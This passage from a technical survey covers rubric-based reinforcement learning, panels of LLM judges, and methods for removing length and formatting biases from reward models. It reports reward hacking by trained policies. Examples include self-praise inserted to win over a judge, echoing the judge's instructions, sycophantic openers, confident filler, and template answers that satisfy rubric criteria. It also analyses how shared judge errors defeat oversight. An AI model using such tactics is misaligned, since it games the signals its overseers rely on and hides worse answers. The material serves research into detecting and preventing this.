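On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with physicians' rubrics, the relative gain was up to 31%. This is weaker evidence of transfer, because the test also used rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. Reference answers also account for part of the improvement. In a smaller experiment, the HealthBench score was 23.9% after training on direct scores, 31.7% when the judge scoring directly could see a reference answer, 32.0% with rubrics written without references, and 35.9% with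 rubrics written from references.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared GPT-4o-mini as a training judge with three stronger judges. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three stronger judges rejected. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

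Using a stronger judge for training solved only part of the problem. In medicine, the three strong judges preferred the model trained with gpt-oss-120b to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness.

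*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of this kind of loss to the weighted sum. After medical rubric training, Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physicians' criteria that training had not used, which cover whether the answer makes the right decision for the user. Answers had become four times as long, but shortening them by 42% did not restore the score. In tests on the untrained model's answers, merely naming a relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

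The proposed fix, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and credits a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and the HealthBench score to 35.0, but the untrained model's 54.1 was still much higher. A language model, not clinicians, applied the criteria.

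Results outside medicine were better. Training a separate policy for each subject with ordinary weighted-sum rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6. Scores rose 3.6 points on GPQA-Diamond and 15.3 on a writing test, but fell 2.6 on medical exam questions. Two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing.

### Self-praise in Qwen-AgentWorld

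The policy can also learn to tailor its writing to the judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from the Qwen team, describes a model trained to predict how a computer environment will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. An LLM judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the team multiplied the average by 5 to get a rubric score from 5 to 25. For some of the data, a program also gave 25 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The team weighted the rubric and program scores 9 to 1.

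The policy began adding praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

The team responded by basing part of the reward on the program's verdict, which praise could not affect. It also instructed the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was predictable, so that praise would not raise the score in those cases. Finally, it extracted the final prediction before judging, which kept the policy's reasoning out of the judge's input.

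The report does not measure how much each change helped. The program was probably not enough by itself. If the 9-to-1 ratio applied within each score, praise that raised the rubric score from 15 to 20 would add 4.5 points, while failing the program's check would subtract only 2.5. Many predictions had no such check.

### Templates built from criteria

Rubrics seem to change the template that answers follow more than they reduce templated answers. The policy learns whatever text meets the most criteria, instead of the layout a judge likes. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. An answer can meet many of the criteria that reward including something by adding standard paragraphs and lists.

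Criteria that recur across prompts make this easier. If "well-organized" appears in thousands of rubrics, opening every answer with a bulleted summary can earn the point each time. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw this happen when they trained Qwen3-8B on fixed rubrics. Late in training, its answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. On medical questions, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training judge kept rising to 72%.

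Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no template earns the same points every time. Late in science training, the stronger judge's average score was 57.4% with half the criteria dropped, compared with 50.4% with all of them, and the policy's entropy was 0.347 compared with 0.295. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when all the criteria were used. The higher entropy doesn't necessarily reflect a wider range of ideas.

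A rubric that has more criteria for some aspects of quality than for others can also push answers towards one pattern. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects got worse as the total rubric score rose, because the policy concentrated on the aspects with the most criteria. They reduced the imbalance by comparing answers separately on each aspect, so that an aspect with ten criteria no longer outweighed one with two.

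## Using several judges

When one language model applies a whole rubric, its mistakes can affect every check. Developers can instead have several judges score each answer and combine the results. This removes much of the error that differs from judge to judge but leaves the errors they share, and current language models share many errors.

### Ways to combine verdicts

In a majority vote, each judge picks the better answer in a pair, and the answer with more votes wins. Other rules combine the judges' scores for each answer by taking their mean, median, or minimum. A disagreement penalty subtracts a multiple of the scores' standard deviation from their mean, so an answer loses more points the more the judges disagree about it.

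Suppose three judges give answer A scores of 9, 9 and 3, and all of them give answer B a 6.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | A |
| Mean | 7 | 6 | A |
| Median | 9 | 6 | A |
| Minimum | 3 | 6 | B |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 4.2 | 6 | B |

The right choice depends on why the third judge gave A a 3. The minimum and the penalty are right if that judge was the only one to detect a false claim, but they reject a good answer if the judge misread it.

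Some of these rules make sense for reward models only after an extra step. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on score differences, so each reward model's scores for a prompt can all include the same arbitrary constant, which can differ between reward models. These constants don't affect which answer has the highest mean, but they can change which judge supplies the lowest or the middle score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Helping or Herding?* by training each reward model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero.

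*RoPoLL* (2026) proves that when some judges on a panel fail, the mean of the panel's scores can be biased without limit. A scale from 1 to 10 limits the bias, but a reward model's scores have no fixed range. The median resists a few broken judges, but not a mistake that most of the panel shares.

The case for panels depends on the judges' errors being independent. When nine people each mislabel 30% of pairs independently, their majority vote is wrong on only about 10%. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows more generally that if voters are right more often than not and err independently, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

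In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early case for applying this idea to language models. Their Panel of LLM Evaluators combined three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On one set of questions with reference answers, the panel's chance-corrected agreement with human annotators was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run.

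However, GPT-4 was a weak comparison. Telling it not to overthink raised its agreement to 0.725, which closed about 70% of the gap. The panel's lead over its best member was also small. Haiku alone reached 0.749 on the same questions, and it beat the panel by 0.873 to 0.867 on one of the other two datasets.

### Shared and judge-specific error

A judge's error on an answer has two parts,

e_j = c + u_j,

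where c is the same for every judge and u_j is specific to judge j. If all the judges add a point for bold text, that point belongs to c. If one judge misreads a date, the mistake belongs to u_j. When the two parts are unrelated, and the judge-specific parts are unrelated to one another, the mean of J judges has the error variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

The second term shrinks as the panel grows. The first term, the common-mode error, stays the same however many judges the developer adds.

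The correlation between two judges' errors is ρ = Var(c)/(Var(c) + Var(u)). From it one can calculate the effective number of judges,

J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ),

which is the number of independent judges whose mean would have the same error variance. At ρ = 0 it equals J, and at ρ = 1 it equals 1. It can never exceed 1/ρ, so judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones even if there are a thousand of them.

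*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a panel of judges when their errors follow a normal distribution. If each judge picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, averaging nine judges with independent errors would raise this to 94%. If the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.391, nine judges would reach only 78%, and an unlimited number would reach 80%.

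### Nine judges worth about two

The value 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, each decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The 1,000 items came from the MNLI dataset, and each had labels from 100 people. A judge's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the human majority's.

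With nine judges and a mean correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Adding more such judges could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Five judges provide 1.96 votes, so the last four add only 0.22. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers. The predicted accuracy in the table comes from simulations in which each judge kept its own error rates but voted independently of the others.

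| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted with independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three sentence datasets, the panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction. On RewardBench it fell 6.8 points short, but every judge did well there, which left less room for a shortfall. Of the four datasets, RewardBench is the closest to labelling preference pairs, and it has the fewest effective votes.

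Some items are hard for everyone, which would produce shared errors even without shared bias. Kohli's simulations accounted for this by grouping items by how much the human annotators disagreed. On MNLI, difficulty measured this way explained 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups. This method still correctly counts an item as shared error when people find it easy but every model gets it wrong.

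More sophisticated voting didn't help much. Kohli tried estimating each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, and weighting judges by their known accuracy. The best stable result closed 11% of the shortfall. Using only the best judge worked better on three of the four datasets, but a developer needs correct labels to know which judge that is.

Human panels seem to do better. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence datasets. The comparison is biased in favor of people in two ways. Kohli drew the ten labels at random from each item's pool of 100, which removes the effect of any habits an individual annotator carried from item to item. The human majority also defined the right answer, so a mistake most people made could not count as a human error.

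A panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is small. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to label e-commerce data, applied the same formula to 21 judge configurations and found about 2.6 effective votes, but its panel still beat every individual judge. On Kohli's SNLI data, by contrast, the best judge was far better than the panel, because weaker judges with similar errors outvoted it.

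### Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers understates the problem, because training searches for answers that score well. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study a simple kind of search in which a policy writes K answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest mean score. Among many candidates, some will have errors that raise their scores, and those are more likely to be kept.

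Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner's score overstates its quality by at most

√(2v · log K)

on average, apart from any constant that the judges add to every answer to the prompt. For normally distributed errors, v is the error variance of the panel's mean. The table gives the bound when each judge's error has a variance of 1. It borrows Kohli's correlation as an illustration, since Kohli measured right and wrong verdicts and not continuous scores.

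| Panel | Best of 4 answers | Best of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.67 | 2.88 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.391 | 1.13 | 1.95 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.391 | 1.04 | 1.80 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.56 | 0.96 |

With K = 64 answers, using nine correlated judges instead of one lowers the bound from about 2.9 to 1.95. Nine independent judges would lower it to 0.96. The bound rises slowly with K, but it is still higher for nine correlated judges choosing among 64 answers than for one judge choosing among four.

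These are upper limits, and in simulations with normally distributed errors the actual overstatement was never more than 56% of the bound. The guarantee assumes that the judges' errors stay equally well behaved as the search continues. Afrin and Shihab warn that this assumption can fail when a policy trains against the judges, because the policy may move towards answers on which the judges' errors are larger.

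They also tested the combination rules on real judges. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. Using the minimum score or the disagreement penalty gave 10.8%. All of these differences could be due to chance. The model solved so few problems that the test could have detected only large effects, but the results give no reason to prefer either cautious rule to the mean.

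### What disagreement can't reveal

If judges disagree about an answer, at least one of them is wrong. Some developers keep only the pairs on which a panel agrees, but Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't justify treating a verdict as safe because the judges agree.

Suppose three judges give the tablecloth list 8, 8 and 7. The list might deserve about 7.7, or it might deserve 5.7 and each judge added two points for formatting. The scores are the same in both cases, so nothing calculated from them alone, such as their mean or spread, can show which is true. This holds for a shared error of any size, because adding an amount to the error and subtracting it from the true quality leaves every score unchanged.

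Disagreement measures the judge-specific part of the error, which averaging already reduces. A panel's mean can therefore be accurate even when its judges often disagree. Judges who agree closely can still be badly wrong, because they can share the same errors. On the 319 MNLI items where all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same verdict, 9.1% of the verdicts were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

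Detecting errors that judges share requires an outside reference, such as human labels, an answer key or a source document. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel's approval of a factual claim is likely to reflect a shared mistake, and checks those claims against evidence.

A stronger language model is a poor anchor by itself. If its own score is 1 point too low, every judge on the panel appears to be 1 point too high, which looks like a shared error. Two anchors with unrelated errors solve this in theory, because comparing their results cancels the errors. In practice, Afrin and Shihab found that the scores of two held-out judges had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A measure of shared error on open-ended prompts could therefore depend heavily on which of the two is the anchor.

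### Panels as training rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues tested panels of reward models in training. At each model size, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. After a policy was trained against one of them, they disagreed more about its answers, especially when they came from different pretraining runs.

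When a single large reward model picked the best of several candidate summaries, its pick beat an ordinary sample 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five reward models that shared a pretraining run, and to 90% with five that were pretrained separately. Averaging the models' scores usually worked as well as any other way of combining them, or nearly as well. Combining models also made reward hacking rarer in reinforcement learning, particularly when they were pretrained separately.

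Training against the panel's mean score did not stop the policy from drifting. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After training, roughly half the policy's answers did. Policies trained against individual members drifted in the same way, and three of the five reached about the same level. In summarisation, training against the panel doubled the length of the summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree usefully near the data they were trained on, but that further away they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

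In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics by asking a judge "Is the answer correct?" and using the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. When the model judged its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching training with an answer key. In longer runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The answers became full of phrases claiming that the conclusion was the only logical one.

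Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the reward over four judges from different developers: the model itself, Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found formulas that most of the judges accepted. Showing the judge the true answer in 10% of prompts, by contrast, kept accuracy stable. With 1%, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse.

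A panel can also pass a narrower kind of mistake on to the model being trained. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5. The judges had to be strict, since models trained with lenient ones learned to answer every question.

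The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that the untrained models answered correctly. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. After training, Llama was tested on new questions about former states and refused to name 98% of the capitals it had previously given correctly. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of these cases, so training had not removed the knowledge.

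A majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers. The two models trained on it refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. Strictness alone explains only part of this. When rejections were random but produced as many abstentions as the single judges did, Qwen lost 19% of the capitals and Llama lost 50%. The vote failed because the judges made the same errors. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually did too. Yue and Vance tested only short factual answers, so the result may not apply to essays or advice.

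Using a panel of judges can improve training if the developer discards answers on which the judges disagree. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with two judges applying the same rubric. Training on the plain mean of the scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a HealthBench score of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training with each judge alone. The score rose to 0.347 when the about 5% of answers on which the judges strongly disagreed had no effect on the update.

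The best version paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini, gave more weight to whichever judge was more certain, and discarded cases where the two disagreed. It scored 0.364, against 0.339 for the best single judge. On a science test with an answer key, its lead of 0.412 to 0.406 could have been due to chance.

The method is sensitive to the threshold for discarding answers. On a subset of HealthBench, it scored 0.301 with a threshold of 0.25, 0.330 with 0.30, 0.273 with 0.35, and 0.314 with no discarding. These differences look more like variation between training runs than evidence that 0.30 is the best threshold. Liu and colleagues also note that the filter doesn't remove biases the judges share, and that it could discard an answer on which one judge correctly noticed a safety problem.

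### Making judges differ

Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models were more useful together when they were pretrained separately, but the evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different developers also helps. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family correlated only about 0.05 more than models from different families, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. *SynthAVE* found a larger difference, with average correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

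*SynthAVE* concludes that a new prompt adds little compared with a new model family, though a developer could more easily give each judge a different rubric than find another model. Asking judges to reason step by step may even be counterproductive. When all of Kohli's judges reasoned before answering, their mean correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456.

Developers can also train members on different data. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) did this with a group of policies that supplied their own rewards. The members started from the same weights, but separate data and updates quickly made their answers more diverse. Accuracy improved only slightly when the group grew from two members to four, and levelled off or dipped at eight, when each member could generate only two answers per prompt.

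A more direct method is to penalise similarity during training. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, built five reward models from one frozen language model by training a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each. Adapters trained this way tend to come out alike. To prevent this, they stacked the adapters' matrices into one matrix A and rewarded a high value of

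‖A‖∗ / ‖A‖_F,

where the numerator is the sum of A's singular values and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. For two identical rows the ratio is 1, and for two perpendicular rows of equal length it is 1.41, so the term pushes the adapters apart.

With Llama 2 7B, this raised accuracy on preference pairs from 71.0% to 72.0%, but with a smaller model accuracy stayed at 69.7%. A policy trained on the mean score of the more diverse reward models still over-optimised that score, as measured by a larger reward model. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the reward models stopped this in the summarisation test. The penalty seems to have worked because the reward models disagreed about unfamiliar answers. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models can agree on a mistake about such answers, even when their weights differ.

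Training ensemble members to differ can also make each of them worse. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) added a bonus for differing predictions when training small language models, not judges. The bonus increased the spread between members to 2.3–2.7 times its former size, but it also raised their average loss, which cancelled 93–106% of the added spread.

The same thing can mislead a developer who tracks the effective number of judges. Take nine judges with a shared error variance of 0.391 and a judge-specific variance of 0.609. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to each judge's scores lowers the correlation between their errors to about 0.2 and raises the effective number from 2.2 to 3.5. But it also raises the error variance of the panel's mean from 0.46 to 0.57. The effective number is measured relative to a single member of the panel, so it can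 rise because the members got worse. A decorrelation method succeeds only if it reduces the error of the combined score, and measuring that error again requires an outside anchor.

### Varied outputs or an average taste

None of the training studies above tested whether using several judges instead of one changes how varied a policy's answers are. Theory suggests that averaging judges' scores helps only where their preferences oppose each other. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) consider reward models drawn independently from the same source, such as repeated training runs. As more of them are averaged, the true quality achieved by the optimal policy approaches what it would be with the source's average reward, so any bias in that average remains.

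Suppose two of three judges favour lists over equally good prose by 1 point, and the third favours prose by 1 point. The mean then favours lists by a third of a point. If the reference policy writes lists half the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 writes them 58% of the time, compared with 73% under a single judge that favours lists. At β = 0.1, the figures are 97% and over 99.99%. The panel keeps a little prose that the single judge would have eliminated, but the policy still nearly collapses to lists. If all three judges favour lists by 1 point, which is plausible because many judges favour markdown, averaging their scores gives the same policy as using one of them.

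The result of DPO depends on whether the developer records the panel's verdict or the individual votes. A majority vote would label the list as better every time, and DPO has no finite optimum when labels are unanimous. Keeping the three votes as separate labels preserves the two-to-one split. The optimal policy would then write lists 80% of the time at β = 0.5, but still 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1.

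Cautious rules could reduce variety further. Suppose eight judges score an unusual joke 9 and one scores it 3, while all nine score a bland joke 6. The mean strongly favours the unusual joke, but the minimum, or a large enough penalty for disagreement, favours the bland one. Such rules protect against answers that most of the panel wrongly score highly, but they also penalise answers that divide opinion, which may be some of the best in humour or fiction.

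## Removing surface features from the reward

If every judge on a panel gives lists an extra point, averaging their scores does not remove it. A developer who knows about the bonus can try to remove it from the reward by subtracting it, training the reward model to ignore lists, or changing the data that the preference came from. Most published work deals with length, but developers have tried similar methods on bold text, lists and flattery.

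When β is small, the correction has to be quite exact. In the earlier example, a 1.14-point bonus for lists led the optimal policy at β = 0.1 to write almost nothing else. If a correction removed nine-tenths of that bonus, the policy would still write lists 76% of the time if it had started out writing them half the time. If the correction removed a tenth too much, the policy would write them 24% of the time.

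### Length penalties

The simplest correction charges for length. The policy trains on

r(x, y) − αL(y),

where L(y) is the number of tokens in the answer and α is the price of each one. Suppose α is 0.002, β is 0.1, and the reward model gives two answers the same score. If one of them is 100 tokens longer, the penalty divides its odds against the shorter one by about 7 at the optimum.

Subtracting 0.002 points per token from the reward is the right correction only if the reward model had been overrating long answers by that amount. Nobody knows the amount in advance, and it may differ between requests, since a comparison of two pension schemes needs more words than a postcode.

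The relation between reward and length also shifts during training, as the policy's answers change. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) therefore tuned α in *ODIN*. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, a length penalty gave better answers at a given length than training without one. Raising the KL coefficient also kept answers short, but it did so by holding the policy close to its starting point, and the answers improved less.

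### Two heads on one reward model

ODIN makes the correction earlier, during reward model training. A reward model normally ends in a single linear layer, called a head, which turns the network's internal representation of a prompt and answer into one number. ODIN has two heads on the same network, one for a quality score r_Q and one for a length score r_L.

During training, the two scores are added together, and the ranking loss applies to their sum:

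−E[log σ(r_Q(x, y₊) + r_L(x, y₊) − r_Q(x, y₋) − r_L(x, y₋))].

This loss alone doesn't determine which head learns about length. A second term assigns the job:

|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation across the answers in a training batch. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. If the labels favour long answers, the length head can account for that preference, so the quality head has less need to.

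A third term, |W_Q W_Lᵀ|, is the absolute value of the dot product of the two heads' weight vectors. It is zero when the vectors are perpendicular, so penalising it discourages the heads from relying on the same features of the representation. ODIN normalises each weight vector so that the quality head can't satisfy both penalties by setting all its weights to zero.

After this training, the developer discards the length head and trains the policy on r_Q alone. Policy training then needs no length penalty and no value of α.

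*ODIN* trained its reward model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people ranked the answers. The loss would work the same way with labels from an LLM judge, but the experiment did not test this.

| Reward model | Rank correlation with length | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy where people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy where people preferred the shorter answer |
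|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.422 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 0.008 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation between reward and length almost disappeared, and accuracy fell by less than one point. But when people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN was still wrong more often than right.

People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. ODIN scored it higher in 82.4% of those pairs and in 54.6% of the rest, or about 73% overall. The ordinary reward model scored it higher in about 78%. Although ODIN's score has almost no correlation with length, it was still higher for the longer answer more often than people preferred that answer.

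This is possible because the correlation mixes answers to different prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 50 and 100 words with scores of 1 and 2, and another has answers of 300 and 350 words with scores of 0.8 and 1.8. Across the four answers, the correlation between length and score is exactly zero, yet the longer answer to each prompt scores higher. As with Landesberg's judge scores, the pooled figure doesn't show the pattern within each prompt, where training would still reward length.

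### Lists and bold text

Zhang and colleagues adapted the two heads to formatting by replacing the length L with the number of bold words or list items.

Bold text caused difficulty because fewer than 2% of answers contained any. If the share were 1%, about 28% of batches of 128 answers would contain no bold text. The correlation would be undefined in those batches because every answer would have a count of zero. Another 59% of batches would contain only one or two answers with bold text, and the correlation would depend almost entirely on how those answers happened to score. If one of them was good, training would push its score down for having bold text.

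They solved this by reordering the data to separate the pairs that contained the format from those that didn't, and skipping the correlation term in any batch without the format. The remaining batches had enough formatted answers to give a steadier estimate.

The table gives each reward model's result on the paired-edit test, where 50% means no preference, and its average accuracy over the four categories of RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues removed test pairs in which only one answer had the format, so a preference for formatting could not affect the accuracy.

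| Correction | Preference for bold | Preference for lists | Average RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Bold, ordinary batches | 56.0% | not reported | 76.1% |
| Bold, reordered batches | 54.5% | not reported | 85.6% |
| Lists, ordinary batches | not reported | 57.0% | 85.5% |
| Lists, reordered batches | not reported | 54.0% | 86.1% |
| Both, reordered batches | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |
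| Deleting pairs with either format | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |

Without reordering, removing the preference for bold text lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Removing the preference for lists did not lower accuracy, probably because lists were about 20 times as common. Deleting every pair that contained either format also removed both preferences, but discarded 57% of the data and produced a much weaker reward model.

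The paper is inconsistent about which head produced these results. Its method section defines r_A as the quality score and r_D as the format score, then states that the evaluation used only r_D. But the loss trains r_D to rise with the amount of formatting, so r_D should favour the formatted version nearly every time. The preferences were close to 50%, as expected from r_A, so the statement is probably a mistake.

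Zhang and colleagues did not report training a policy against the two-head model. Their earlier DPO experiment is a reason for caution, because the policy came to write more lists even though its reward model had almost no preference for them in paired edits. Formatted answers may have had other qualities that the reward model scored highly, such as more detail, which a paired edit holds constant.

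### Counterfactual data, invariance penalties and calibration

ODIN can remove only the features a developer has named. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove every feature unrelated to the prompt, including those nobody has noticed. It trains a robust reward model (RRM) on extra pairs that include answers written for other prompts. In these pairs, an answer written for the prompt is labelled better than one written for another prompt, and two answers written for other prompts are labelled a tie.

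For example, for the question about candle wax, a plain paragraph on ironing out the wax beats a well-formatted guide to repotting orchids. Across many such pairs, formatted answers lose about as often as they win, so formatting no longer predicts the label. Liu and colleagues kept the new pairs that an ordinary reward model predicted poorly, which increased the dataset from 700,000 to 2.4 million pairs.

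This method assumes that a surface feature matters equally little for every prompt. Lists don't fit that assumption well, since they help in a recipe but look odd in a condolence note. It also assumes that even a rejected answer is acceptable for its own prompt, and so should rank above one taken from another prompt.

The original pairs stay in the data with the same labels. A flexible reward model could therefore learn to ignore lists in off-topic answers but still reward them when both answers are on topic, as is usual during policy training. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, mostly because accuracy on the harder chat questions rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

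Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, return to named features but use a stricter penalty than correlation. They sort answers into bins, for example by length, and penalise differences between the distributions of rewards in different bins:

L_rank + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′).

L_rank is the usual ranking loss, P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m, and the sum covers every pair of bins. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. A reward that peaked at medium-length answers could have zero correlation with length, but this penalty would still detect that the reward depends on length.

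Requiring rewards to have the same distribution across length bins makes sense only if quality doesn't depend on length. If long answers really are better on average, the penalty removes part of what the reward model should learn. A conditional version compares bins separately within the preferred and rejected answers, so the preferred group can contain more long answers. Wang and colleagues note that even then, independence is necessary but not sufficient for a reward to ignore a feature.

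They tested the penalty by adding a phrase to the training data, so that "Yes, you are right" opened 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. They then trained policies with PPO and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 93% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 63%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 20%.

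The conditional version did not always work better. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, it lowered accuracy from about 74% to 59%, while the unconditional version raised it to 88%. On restaurant reviews, both versions exceeded 94%. A developer would need to test both on their own task.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the reward model's internal representation into two parts, which avoids having to name the surface features. The model computes the reward from one part. A second network is trained to predict the preferred answer from the other part, while the representation is trained to prevent that prediction from succeeding. On mathematics and dialogue, they report higher reward accuracy and better policies, with less sensitivity to length and flattery.

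However, the method treats whatever predicts the labels as the "causal" part. If an LLM judge consistently rewards lists, then lists predict its labels, and the method would let them affect the reward. The method may therefore be better at removing accidental patterns than a judge's consistent preferences.

Calibration after training adjusts the reward model's scores without changing the model. Zeyu Huang and colleagues proposed a version for length in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025). It fits a smooth curve of average reward against length and subtracts the curve's value from each score. This takes little compute, but it treats every average difference between short and long answers as bias. If 300-word answers score a point higher than 100-word ones on average, and half of that gap reflects better quality, calibration still removes the whole point.

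Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this calibration on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation between reward and length, pooled across prompts, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers, and the same four did so more strongly than before. Like ODIN's batch correlation, the pooled correlation did not capture the comparisons that matter for selecting an answer.

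### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues also criticize these methods more broadly. Surface features tend to occur together, so a policy that no longer gains from one may gain from another. They call this reward bias substitution and demonstrate it with an ordinary length penalty.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They used a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four training runs at each level. They then asked the trained models short factual questions from TriviaQA and had them state how likely each answer was to be right.

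| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
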